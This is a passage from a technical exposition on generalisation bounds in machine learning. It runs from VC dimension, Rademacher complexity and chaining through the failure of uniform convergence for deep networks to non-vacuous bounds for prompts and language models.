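Sutherland (2025), in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, proves the lemma by showing that a class H never has more labellings of a set S than S has shattered subsets, counting the empty set as shattered. If there is only one labelling, the empty set is enough. Otherwise, some point x in S gets both labels, and the proof splits H into H₊, which labels x with 1, and H₋, which labels it with 0. Each labelling of S by H comes from exactly one half, and by induction each half shatters at least as many subsets as it has labellings. If both halves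 shatter a subset T, it is counted twice, but H then also shatters T together with x, which neither half can do alone. So H shatters at least as many subsets as the sum of the two halves' counts. No shattered subset has more than d points, and S has at most (en/d)^d subsets of that size or smaller.

A finite class needs at least 2^d hypotheses to shatter d points, so its VC dimension is at most log₂ |H|. The 1,024 filters that give each of ten senders a fixed label reach this limit, because they can label ten emails from ten different senders in every possible way. The 2³² thresholds have a VC dimension of only 1, although log₂ |H| is 32. Storing the thresholds with more digits increases log₂ |H| without limit but leaves the VC dimension unchanged.

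The bounds that use the VC dimension have worse constants, though. For the linear classifier with 100 weights and 10,000 emails, Sauer's lemma gives an allowance of 71 points with the standard ghost-sample bound and 37 with Krishnamurthy's, compared with 33 from counting 32-bit weights.

The examples above might suggest that the VC dimension is roughly the number of parameters. A class with one parameter can show otherwise. Let h label a number x by the sign of sin(ax), where a can be any real number. *VC Dimension* (2025), a set of exercises from a course on statistical machine learning, proves that this class shatters the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, for as many points as we like. To get the labels minus, plus, minus on the first three, take

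a = (1 + 10 + 1,000)π = 1,011π.

The sum includes 10 and 1,000 because the first and third labels are minus, and omits 100 because the second is plus. At x = 0.1, sin(101.1π) is negative, at x = 0.01, sin(10.11π) is positive, and at x = 0.001, sin(1.011π) is negative. Multiplying by x moves the decimal point so that the digit for that x lands in the units place. Digits further left contribute even multiples of π, which don't affect the sine, and digits further right are too small to change its sign.

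This class has infinite VC dimension, so no guarantee can cover every distribution. Harman, Kulkarni and Narayanan study when sin(ωx) can come arbitrarily close to any values between −1 and 1 at a given set of points, rather than just match their signs. It can if and only if no point is a sum of rational multiples of the others. The points 0.1 and 0.01 don't meet this condition, even though sin(ωx) can take any combination of signs at them.

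The single parameter a can do this only because it has unlimited digits. Fitting 10,000 arbitrary labels takes a number with about 10,000 digits, which just stores the labels. The VC dimension of this idealised class gives no guarantee. But if the parameter is limited to 32 bits, the class has at most 2³² members, so its VC dimension is at most 32, and the finite-class bound, which only counts hypotheses, allows a gap of 3.6 percentage points.

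### Random signs instead of a count

The growth function considers the worst possible set of points. Rademacher complexity instead measures a class on the sample at hand, by how well it can fit pure noise. Toss a fair coin for each example to get a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1. The Rademacher complexity of H on the sample is

Rad = E[ max over h in H of (σ₁ℓ(h, z₁) + … + σₙℓ(h, zₙ)) / n ],

where the expectation is over the coin tosses only. A single hypothesis has a complexity of zero, because its signed losses cancel out on average. If a class contains every labelling, some hypothesis will always have its losses exactly where the signs are positive, and the complexity is 1/2.

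The ghost sample connects this quantity to the gap. The true error of h is its expected error on a ghost sample, so the expected largest value of R(h) − R̂(h) is at most the expected largest difference between the two measured errors. Exchanging a real example for its ghost partner flips the sign of one term in this difference without changing the distribution, so we may attach a random sign to each term. Splitting the result into a real part and a ghost part gives

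E[ max over h of (R(h) − R̂(h)) ] ≤ 2E[Rad].

For a finite class, Massart's lemma bounds the right-hand side. Take N vectors of length at most B and let X be the largest of their signed sums, divided by n. Each signed sum divided by n is sub-Gaussian with σ = B/n. For any s > 0, the exponential of sX is at most the sum of the N separate exponentials, so

e^(sE[X]) ≤ E[e^(sX)] ≤ N e^(s²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms and choosing the best s gives E[X] ≤ σ√(2 ln N). The sum over N exponentials serves the same purpose as the union bound.

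With losses between 0 and 1, each vector of n losses has length at most √n, and the lemma gives Rad ≤ √(2 ln |H|/n). Subtracting 1/2 from every loss doesn't change Rad and halves the largest possible length, so Rad is in fact at most half of that. The factor of 2 from the ghost sample then cancels the saving, and the expected largest gap in one direction is at most

√( 2 ln |H| / n ).

Apart from the terms for δ, this bound is twice the finite-class bound, so using random signs doesn't help when the class is finite. It does let us replace |H| with the number of labellings of the sample, even though those labellings depend on the data. For the 10,001 labellings of the spam scores, the expected largest gap is at most 4.3 points. McDiarmid's inequality adds 1.4 points, giving a bound of 5.7 points that holds in both directions for 95% of samples.

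We can also calculate the complexity of thresholds without Massart's lemma. If we sort the scores and read the signs in order, each threshold selects all scores up to some point, so its signed sum is the position of a random walk after that many steps. The highest point of a fair walk of 10,000 steps is about 79 on average, which makes Rad about 0.79 percentage points. Doubling this and adding 1.36 gives an allowance of 2.9 points. Massart's lemma gave a larger number because it doesn't use the fact that neighbouring thresholds differ on a single email. It would give the same number for 10,001 unrelated labellings.

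### Chaining

Covers, growth functions and Massart's lemma all leave a factor of ln n in the bound for an infinite class, but a random walk reaches a height of order √n, with no logarithm. Chaining removes the ln n factor by comparing hypotheses in stages, from coarse to fine.

The signed sum over the first 6,875 scores is the sum over the first 5,000, plus the sum over the next 1,250, plus the sum over the next 625. We can reach every threshold by adding blocks of length 5,000, 2,500, 1,250 and so on, leaving out those we don't need. There is one candidate for the block of 5,000, two for the block of 2,500, and four for the block of 1,250. The number of candidates doubles at each stage, which increases its logarithm only slightly, while the typical size of a block's sum shrinks by a factor of √2. If we apply Massart's lemma to each stage and add the results, the later stages contribute less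 and less, and the total is at most about 4.5/√n for any n.

With 10,000 scores, this bounds the Rademacher complexity by 4.5 points, while applying Massart's lemma once gives a bound of 2.1 and the true value is 0.79. The chaining bound is tighter than the Massart bound only for samples of more than 10¹⁷ scores. Chaining proves that the rate needs no logarithm, but for a class this simple it doesn't give a provider a better numerical bound at any realistic sample size.

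The same method works for any class of finite VC dimension. Haussler's covering lemma states that (C/r)^d labellings are enough to match every labelling in the class on all but a share r of the points, where C is a constant and the number of points doesn't matter. Halving r therefore adds only d ln 2 to the logarithm of the number of representatives. According to Alon and colleagues, Dudley's chaining method from 1978, together with results by Haussler and Talagrand from the 1990s, shows that a sample size of order

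(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

is enough for all gaps to be at most ε. For suitable distributions it is also necessary, so for losses of 0 or 1 the question is settled up to the constant.

### All thresholds for the price of one

For thresholds, even the constant is known. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality states that

P(some t has |F̂(t) − F(t)| > ε) ≤ 2exp(−2nε²).

The right-hand side is the same as in Hoeffding's inequality for a single t. The allowance for all 2³² thresholds, or for all real numbers, is therefore 1.4 points. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved the inequality in 1956 with an unspecified constant in place of the first 2. Birnbaum and McCarty conjectured the best constant in 1958, and Massart confirmed it in 1990 with a mild restriction on the failure probability. Reeve removed that restriction for the one-sided version in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart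 inequality* (2024).

Reeve's proof replaces the union bound with an argument about gambling. For a fixed λ > 0 and every t with F(t) > 0, define

M(t) = (1 + λ/F(t))^(nF̂(t)) / (1 + λ)ⁿ.

M(t) is large when far more scores than expected are at most t, and its expectation is 1 for every t. By Markov's inequality, M(t) reaches 1/δ at a given t with probability at most δ. If we know how many scores are at most t, each of them is also at most a smaller value s with probability F(s)/F(t), independently of the others. A short calculation with the binomial distribution then shows that the expected value of M(s) is M(t). So as t decreases, M behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. It starts at 1 and is never negative, so by Doob's maximal inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, the same bound as for a single t. Reeve then shows that a single choice of λ is good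 enough for all t.

Four billion thresholds need no more allowance than one, partly because Hoeffding's inequality is loose for a single threshold. It bounds the probability of a gap above 1.36 points at 5%, but at the median score the actual probability is about 0.7%. The probability that the largest gap over all t exceeds 1.36 points is about 5%. Considering all thresholds therefore makes failure several times more likely, but the bound for one threshold was already loose enough to cover the increase.

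The table compares the allowances for 10,000 scores and δ = 0.05.

| Method | Allowance (points) | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound over 2³² thresholds | 3.6 | Most thresholds are nearly identical |
| Union bound over 999 representatives | 2.4 | The representatives' errors still overlap |
| Standard ghost-sample bound | 10.7 | Labellings overlap, and comparing two samples loses a factor of 4 |
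| Massart's lemma, 10,001 labellings | 5.7 | Labellings overlap |
| Rademacher complexity of the random walk | 2.9 | The factor of 2 from the ghost sample is unnecessary here |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | 1.4 | Almost nothing |

The last method does best because it uses the order of the thresholds: each one accepts everything that the lower ones accept. The ghost-sample bound can't use this order because it covers every class with the same growth function, including classes that aren't ordered this way.

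### Predictions that are real numbers

VC dimension applies to hypotheses with two possible outputs. For a model that returns a probability of spam, we need a measure that ignores small differences. A class shatters a set of points at scale γ if we can fix a level at each point so that, for every way of labelling the points high or low, some function in the class is at least γ/2 above the level at every high point and at least γ/2 below it at every low point. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the largest number of points that the class can shatter in this way.

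If we know this dimension only at scale γ, we can't in general guarantee a gap below γ, however large the sample. Consider the class of all functions with values strictly between −γ/2 and γ/2. Its fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is zero, because no two values are far enough apart. But for a continuous distribution, some function in the class is close to −γ/2 on every example in the sample and close to γ/2 everywhere else, so its sample average is almost γ below its true mean. The best possible target is therefore a gap of γ + ε, where more data reduces ε.

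Reaching this target took almost thirty years. According to *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (2026), the first general result, from 1997, guaranteed only a gap of at most a constant times γ, where the constant was at least 10. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* reduced the constant to 1 in May 2026, but its sample size still had extra logarithmic factors. Others had found the best sample size, but only with a larger constant. In October 2026, Alon, Hanneke, Moran and Waknine proved that the best sample size can be achieved with a constant of 1. For functions with values between −1 and 1 and fat-shattering dimension d at scale γ, a sample size of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² keeps all gaps to at most γ + ε. This matches the result for VC dimension, and they show that no better bound is possible in general from the dimension at scale γ alone.

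Their proof needed a better version of chaining. The covers available for such a class have a radius of at least about γ/2, so a function's representatives in two successive covers can be almost γ apart, however many stages we add. With the classical chaining bound, this gives a gap of 4γ. Alon and colleagues instead move each new representative towards the previous one. The new representative only has to stay close to the functions that both represent, and some position always achieves this while the steps between stages shrink to zero. This leaves an error of γ.

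## Large neural networks, where the bound becomes vacuous

A neural network computes its predictions from adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, which training changes step by step to reduce the loss on the sample. If we count every setting that a computer can store, a network with a million 32-bit parameters has an ln |H| of about 22.2 million. With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05,

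√( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n) ) ≈ √( 22,200,000 / 100,000 ) ≈ 14.9.

This is an allowance of 1,490 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing the allowance to ten points would require about 1.1 billion images, and even reducing it to 100 points would require 11 million.

Even with one bit per parameter instead of 32, the allowance is 2.6. If the network makes no errors on the sample, we can use ln(|H|/δ)/n, which shrinks faster as n grows. With 32-bit parameters, however, this is still 444 for 50,000 images and falls to 0.1 only at about 220 million. With 50,000 images, the square-root allowance is below 1 only for networks with fewer than about 4,500 32-bit parameters.

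### Networks that fit random labels

Much larger networks nevertheless do well with 50,000 images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several of them on CIFAR-10. They then replaced every training label with one of the ten categories chosen at random and trained the networks again with the same settings. The table gives error rates in percent for training without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images) or weight decay (a penalty on large weights). With the true labels, all four networks had a training error of zero.

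| Network | Parameters | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 90.2 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 23.9 | 0.2 | 90.1 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 47.6 | 0.0 | 89.5 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.5 | 0.7 | 89.4 |

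Random labels can't be predicted, so the networks' test error was 90%, the same as guessing among ten categories. The networks memorised the training labels, which took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true ones. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 categories, a larger network got 95% of the random training labels right.

A bound that depends only on n, δ and H has the same value for both experiments. It must be at least about 90 points to cover the gap with random labels, so it can't explain why the gap with true labels is only 14 points.

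Zhang and colleagues found that regularisation, meaning training methods that discourage complicated solutions, helps but doesn't account for the results. When they switched all of it off, the ImageNet network's test error on true labels rose from 22% to 40%, still far below the 99.9% expected from guessing. With weight decay and dropout (which randomly disables parts of the network during training) switched on, the network still fitted 91% of the random labels. AlexNet was an exception, since it failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when trained with weight decay.

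### Why no bound on the whole class can be small

A construction by Zhang and colleagues shows why neither a better proof nor one that uses the distribution of real images could give a small bound for the same class. They prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2N + d weights can produce any desired outputs on N different inputs with d coordinates each. The network first reduces each input to a weighted sum of its coordinates, chosen so that no two inputs get the same sum. It has N hidden units, and the j-th unit switches on just below the j-th smallest sum. Only the first unit is active on the input with the smallest sum, so its output weight can be set to give that input the right value. The second unit's output weight can then be set to give the next input the right value without affecting the first, and so on.

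The images in their CIFAR-10 experiments have 28 × 28 pixels and three colours, so d = 2,352. About a million real-valued weights are therefore enough to fit any labels on 498,000 images. Suppose that the distribution draws images uniformly from a fixed archive of that size and that every image has its correct label. The argument then takes three steps:

1. Draw any sample of 50,000 images. Some setting of the weights labels all of them correctly and every other image in the archive wrongly.
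2. This setting has a measured error of zero and a true error of at least 1 − 50,000/498,000, or about 90%.
3. A valid bound for the whole class must cover this setting, so it must allow a gap of about 90 points.

The first two steps hold for every sample, and neither depends on how the bound is proved. Covers, growth functions and chaining cannot give a bound below 90 points, because a gap of that size actually exists.

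We can draw two independent samples of 50,000 images from a distribution with an unlimited supply. If the class can fit any labels on all 100,000 images, some setting labels every image in the first sample correctly and every image in the second incorrectly. Its two measured errors differ by 100 points, so at least one of them is 50 points or more from its true error. Since this happens for every such pair, a two-sided allowance below 50 points fails on at least half of all samples.

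### Restricting the class to what training finds

Training on true labels didn't return these bad settings, so we could define H as the set of networks that training returns on typical samples from D. This set depends on the distribution and the training procedure but not on the particular sample, so it is a valid choice of H. Nobody can list its members, but a proof may need only a property they share. Many researchers have tried properties based on the size of the weights, because some bounds for classes with small weights don't depend on the number of parameters.

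Small weights are an imperfect guide to test error. Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST handwritten digits with the smallest weights that reproduce every training label. When they preprocessed the images, the length of the weight vector rose from about 220 to 390, but the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, by Nagarajan and Kolter, reports a more serious problem, which is that some bounds grow with the training set even as test error falls. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on increasingly large subsets of MNIST, updating the weights after each example and stopping when 99% of the training examples were correct by a fixed margin. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), so ten times as much data reduced it by about 63%. Two published bounds based on weight sizes grew at least as fast as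 n^0.68, so the same increase in data made them at least 4.8 times as large.

These bounds have √n in the denominator, but their numerators grew faster. The distance of the trained weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4. The product of the layers' spectral norms grew about in proportion to n, where a layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch its input. The bounds behaved better with larger training batches, so the exact exponents are specific to this setting.

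### A classifier that generalises without uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter then ask whether any restriction of this kind could work, and give an example where the tightest possible one fails. Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, where D is very large. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, so it always determines the label. The noise is normally distributed, with mean zero and variance 32/D in each coordinate, and is independent of the label.

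The classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of all the coordinates. Its weights start at zero, and for each example, training adds the input multiplied by its label y to the weights. The n signals add in the same direction, so the signal weights become 2nu. The noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label.

For n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the table gives the two parts of the weighted sum, multiplied by the label so that a positive total means a correct prediction.

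| Input | Signal part | Noise part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh example | 4 | about 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The signal part is 2nu · 2u = 4n‖u‖² = 4 on every input. On a fresh example, the noise is almost at right angles to the noise weights, so it rarely changes the prediction, and the true error is about 0.004%. On a training example, the noise weights include that example's own noise vector, which contributes its squared length, about 32. If we reverse the sign of the noise but keep the signal and the label, this contribution becomes about −32, which outweighs the signal part and makes the prediction wrong.

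Reversing the noise in every example of the sample S gives a second sample, S′. The classifier learned from S misclassifies every example in S′. But the noise distribution is symmetric, so S′ is as likely to occur as S.

To apply uniform convergence, we choose a set of typical samples with total probability at least 1 − δ and let H contain only the classifiers that training returns on those samples. Both S and S′ are in the chosen set with probability at least 1 − 2δ, which is 90% for δ = 0.05. When they are, the bound must hold for the classifier learned from S with its error measured on S′. This classifier misclassifies every example in S′, but its true error is about 0.004%, so the bound must allow a gap of more than 99.9 points. The classifier's gap on S is about 0.004 points.

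We can't avoid this by leaving out the bad samples, because almost every sample is bad for the classifier learned from its mirror image, and we may leave out only a fraction δ of all samples.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network. They drew points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell the spheres apart. Its test error fell as the sample grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network misclassified all of these points, although they have the same distribution as the training points. They conjecture that large networks often learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities around the training examples.

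Nagarajan and Kolter point out that the theorem concerns only two-sided bounds. The classifier in the example looks worse on S′ than it really is, while users mainly worry about classifiers that look better than they are. In the linear example, we could keep only classifiers with a true error of at most 0.01%, and then none could look more than 0.01 percentage points better than it is. But this one-sided bound assumes the low true error that we wanted to prove. According to Nagarajan and Kolter, existing proof techniques in effect bound both directions, even for PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually written in one-sided form.

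The theorem covers specific constructed problems, and only the conjecture extends it to deep networks in general. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) overstates the theorem by describing it as a proof that every uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning.

### Bounding a simpler stand-in

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that uniform convergence doesn't have to apply to the learned classifier itself. We can apply it to a surrogate, a related classifier that depends less on the details of the sample. Write Q for the surrogate. Then

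R(ĥ) − R̂(ĥ) = [R(ĥ) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − R̂(Q)] + [R̂(Q) − R̂(ĥ)].

Uniform convergence has to bound only the middle bracket. The other two are the differences between the surrogate and the original, one on fresh data and one on the sample.

Their example resembles the reversed noise. Suppose each input is a string of 100 bits, all strings are equally likely, and the label indicates whether at most half of the bits are 1. The learned classifier labels every string correctly except those made by flipping every bit of a training input, and it gets even those right if they are also in the sample. With 10,000 training examples, it errs on at most 10,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings. But flipping every bit of every training input gives a sample that was as likely as the real one, and the classifier gets almost all of it wrong.

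The surrogate replaces the first 30 bits of every training input with new random bits for each prediction. It can err on an input only if the new bits of some training example match the opposite of that input. The probability of this is at most 10,000/2³⁰, or about 0.001%, for any input. The true and measured errors of every surrogate therefore differ by at most 0.001 percentage points on every sample, including the flipped one. Redrawing the bits doesn't change the expected true error, so the result also applies to the original classifier on average.

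This shows that uniform convergence can fail for one classifier and still be part of an explanation. But in the example we can count the original classifier's errors directly, whereas for a real network someone has to find a suitable surrogate and bound the other two bracketed terms by different means. The thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that the positive results in this area need either a surrogate or a restricted problem setting.

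### Considering only predictors with no training error

The bad classifier in the linear example misclassifies every example in S′. Training on S′ would never return it, so a bound that covers only hypotheses with zero training error excludes it. The fast bound ln(|H|/δ)/n already applies only to such hypotheses.

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, test the idea on linear regression with squared loss. The labels contain random noise of variance σ², so no predictor can have a risk below σ². The inputs have a few useful features and a huge number of junk features, each with a tiny variance. The learning procedure returns the shortest weight vector that fits the noisy labels exactly. The weights on the junk features absorb the label noise but hardly affect predictions on fresh inputs, so the risk still approaches σ².

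Two-sided uniform convergence fails here too. Suppose there are no useful features and we flip the sign of every junk feature in the sample. The predictor returns −y where the label is y, so its average squared error is 4σ². Its true risk is σ², so the bound must be at least 3σ², although the real gap is σ². Zhou and colleagues prove the same failure for many procedures that fit the labels exactly, however tightly we restrict the class.

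The bound becomes exact if we consider only predictors with zero training error. Among those whose weight vectors are at most α times as long as the shortest, the largest risk approaches α²σ². At α = 1 this is σ², the best possible risk, and at α = 1.1 it is 21% higher. The result requires both short weights and a perfect fit.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extend this from junk features to linear regression with any normally distributed inputs. With high probability, every weight vector w that fits the sample exactly and has length at most B satisfies

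R(w) ≤ (1 + γ) B² E‖x‖² / n,

where γ goes to zero as n grows and B is at least the length of the true weight vector. In favourable cases the shortest exact fit has a length of about σ√(n/E‖x‖²), and putting this in for B gives σ². The constant in front has to be close to 1, because a bound of 2σ² could never show that the predictor is nearly optimal. According to Zhou and colleagues, an earlier theorem for general data had a constant of up to 200,000, multiplied by the cube of ln n.

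These results refute the general claim that uniform convergence can't explain how a model fits noise and still predicts well. They don't yet cover neural networks, because Koehler and colleagues assume a linear model and normally distributed inputs, although they see no reason why such a bound shouldn't hold more widely. For a large network, requiring a perfect fit doesn't rule out the setting that is right on 50,000 images and wrong on the rest of the archive. Another restriction is needed as well, and using weight sizes gave poor results in the measurements on MNIST.

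### Preferring some solutions instead of excluding the rest

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that generalisation in large networks seems puzzling because the wrong bounds are used. Bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity grow with what the class could fit. The weighted bounds depend instead on the hypothesis that training returned, with a smaller allowance for shorter descriptions. Wilson's main idea is a soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions that doesn't rule out others.

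One example is a polynomial of degree 150, fitted with a penalty that grows with the power of x. It can pass through points that are pure noise, but if the points lie on a straight line, it fits a line, because the penalty discourages high powers unless the data require them. Any bound for the whole class of such polynomials would be vacuous, just as it is for neural networks, but few people would find the polynomial's behaviour mysterious.

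Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise sense in which such large networks are simple. In a later version of their paper, they proposed that a good measure of generalisation must give different results for true and random labels. Weighted bounds can meet this requirement. Recording a random choice among ten categories for each of 50,000 images takes about 166,000 bits. Anyone with the images and a network that fits these labels could reconstruct the labels, so no code can describe the network in fewer bits on average. The allowance is then at least 107 points, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. A network that has learned the true labels may have a much shorter description, and researchers have used such descriptions to prove informative bounds for compressed networks.

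This reply doesn't refute either negative result. A uniform bound over every function a large network can represent is still vacuous. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the learned classifier has a million random noise weights, so its description is long. If we set those weights to zero, an ordinary bound works, but it applies only to the shortened classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter show that two-sided bounds remain nearly vacuous for the original classifier even if each hypothesis gets its own allowance.

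Weighted bounds also don't explain why training finds networks with short descriptions. Wilson doubts that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, is essential. In an experiment Wilson cites, researchers drew parameters at random until a network fit the data, and the results were competitive with ordinary training. Wilson suggests that as networks grow, simple solutions take up a larger share of the parameter settings that fit the data, but calls the reason an open question.

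### Limits on any bound of this kind

When the hypothesis class is very large compared with the sample (the overparameterised setting), even a bound calculated from the training set and the learned hypothesis can't be close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every distribution. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves this.

The archive of 498,000 images suggests why. The same 50,000 labelled images and the same network could come from an archive where the network is right about the remaining images or from one where it is wrong. A valid bound has to allow for the second archive, so it is far too high for the first. A bound can also take the algorithm into account, but if the algorithm does well on certain distributions, no such bound can be accurate for it on every distribution. A bound can still be tight on the problems we care about, but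 only if it includes an assumption that favours them, such as a code that gives their solutions short descriptions.

A perfect fit to the data doesn't by itself guarantee generalisation. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2026) constructs problems with convex losses, and a number of parameters proportional to the sample size, where every hypothesis that minimises the empirical risk fails to generalise.

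Several recent bounds cover only the parameter settings that training passes through on the actual sample. This set is far smaller than the whole class, but it depends on the data, which the finite-class bound doesn't allow. Leroux and colleagues show that most of these bounds have the same form. The gap is at most of order

√( (complexity of the path + dependence on the data + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

The first term describes the shape of the path, for instance by how many small balls are needed to cover it. The second accounts for choosing the set after seeing the data, by measuring how much information the path contains about the sample. This second term is reportedly intractable for the optimisers used in practice.

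The newest of these bounds replace the information term with a stability assumption, which requires the path to change only slightly when a few training examples are exchanged. This assumption is also hard to justify for neural networks. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) objects that the classical stability results need a global limit on how fast the loss can change with the parameters, which isn't available for the non-convex losses of deep networks. Zhang and colleagues point out that uniform stability, the strongest version, is a property of the algorithm and doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't distinguish a network that learned the true labels from one that memorised random ones.

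## Bounds that say something about present models

The weighted bound becomes informative for a large network once somebody finds a short description of the network. Since 2023, researchers have done this for prompts, language models and models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. For each result, we have to check whether the bound covers the model that people use or only a compressed version of it, whether the researchers fixed the code before seeing the data, and whether the guarantee holds for data from any other source.

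### Prompts as hypotheses

Suppose the mail provider buys access to a large language model, leaves its weights alone, and searches for an instruction that makes it label emails correctly. The search can change only the prompt, so each prompt is one hypothesis. For prompts of B tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens, |H| = V^B and

ln |H| = B ln V.

With a vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens, each token in the prompt adds 10.8 to log |H|. For δ = 0.05, the one-sided allowance for a ten-token prompt is 7.5 percentage points on 10,000 emails and 23.6 points on 1,000. The number of weights in the model doesn't affect the bound, because the weights are the same for every prompt.

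*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applies this count to CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and texts into vectors. The developer writes a short text for each category, and CLIP assigns each image to the category whose text vector is closest. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so with ten tokens per category, ln |H| is about 108,000. On 1.28 million training images, the allowance is about 21 percentage points.

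Akinwande and colleagues reduce this allowance by giving the prompts unequal weights. A prompt's weight is the probability that a language model gives to its text, so a natural phrase adds less to the logarithmic term in the bound than a random string does. If each token had a probability of 5%, it would add 3.0 instead of 10.8, and the allowance would fall from 21 points to 11. Their greedy search extends one category's text at a time, tries every token in the vocabulary, and keeps the one with the lowest training error. A second version also penalises improbable tokens, which makes it a form of structural risk minimisation.

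The table gives upper limits on the error rate in percent. The earlier bounds are for networks trained on the benchmark itself, and they use weights fixed before seeing the data.

| Benchmark | Prompt bound | Best earlier bound |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.3 | 58.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.6 | 94.6 |
| ImageNet | 31.9 | 93.0 |

The ImageNet bound is within six points of the classifier's test error, and it applies to the classifier itself, without any compression. The comparison with earlier bounds favours the prompts, though, because those bounds had to account for everything the network learned about images, while this one leaves out what CLIP had already learned. Leaving that out is valid only if CLIP doesn't depend on the sample. CLIP was trained on images gathered from the internet long after these benchmarks became public, so some overlap is possible. The guarantee also covers only the benchmark's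 own distribution. On the ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, the accuracy of ordinary classifiers fell by more than the gap between this bound and the test error.

Guaranteeing that longer prompts generalise takes more data. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves a uniform bound for prompts of up to L tokens, for which a sample size of order L is enough, up to logarithmic factors. It also proves that this dependence on L is essentially the best possible. If a prompt's length exceeds the order of the sample size, it may work on the sample but fail on new data.

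### A prompt chosen on 160 examples

People often tune a prompt on a few dozen examples, and with so few, the bound's penalty for even ten tokens is too large. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) weight each prompt by the probability that a language model produces it as the continuation of a text about the task. This reduces the penalty for natural prompts.

They tested this on online comments labelled as hate speech or not, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. An automatic search proposed edits to the prompt over 200 steps, minimising either the error or the bound. The table gives errors and bounds in percent, for δ = 0.1 and with all bounds adjusted to 160 examples.

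| Prompt | Text in front | Cost, −ln(weight) | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | Task description | 26.9 | 17.5 | 14.5 | 64.4 |
| Optimised for accuracy | Task description | 83.3 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 95.3 |
| Optimised for the bound | None | 44.5 | 13.3 | 14.9 | 73.4 |
| Optimised for the bound | Task description | 17.4 | 13.1 | 11.2 | 46.8 |
| Optimised for the bound | Learned from earlier prompts | 28.9 | 13.3 | 10.4 | 58.7 |

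The search for accuracy returned a prompt with a long definition that lists race, religion and other characteristics. This prompt had the lowest training error, but not the lowest test error. The prompt with the best bound was "Is this hate speech?" Its complexity term is 17.4, compared with 54 for five tokens under equal weights. The simple weighted bound for this prompt is 38%, while Madras and colleagues get 46.8% because they use a different PAC-Bayes formula.

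A bound of 46.8% is only slightly below the 50% error of random guessing, so the result mainly shows that a bound can be non-vacuous at this sample size. The weights can be based on the task description as long as its author wrote it without consulting the sample. The learned text in the last row came from prompts found by an earlier search, so its bound is valid only if that search used examples outside the sample.

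### What a language model's weights cost

For the weights themselves, the ratio of data to parameters matters most. The million-parameter image network in the last section had 20 parameters per training image. For language models, the usual recipe for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of computation uses about 20 training tokens per parameter.

Storing each parameter in four bits takes 4 ln 2 = 2.77 nats per parameter, where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. With 20 training tokens per parameter, this is 0.14 nats per token, compared with 0.035 for one-bit parameters. If the tokens were independent examples with losses between 0 and 1, the bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss would be √(0.14/2), or about 0.26, for four bits and 0.13 for one bit. These figures are the same for a hundred million parameters and a hundred billion, because the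 number of parameters cancels out when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed.

The remaining obstacles are that language models are scored by the log loss, which has no upper limit, and that the tokens of a text are not independent.

### Bounding the log loss

The log loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A single token with a probability near zero can make the average as large as we like. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solve this with prediction smoothing. They mix the model's prediction with a uniform one:

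p_smoothed = (1 − α)·p + α/V.

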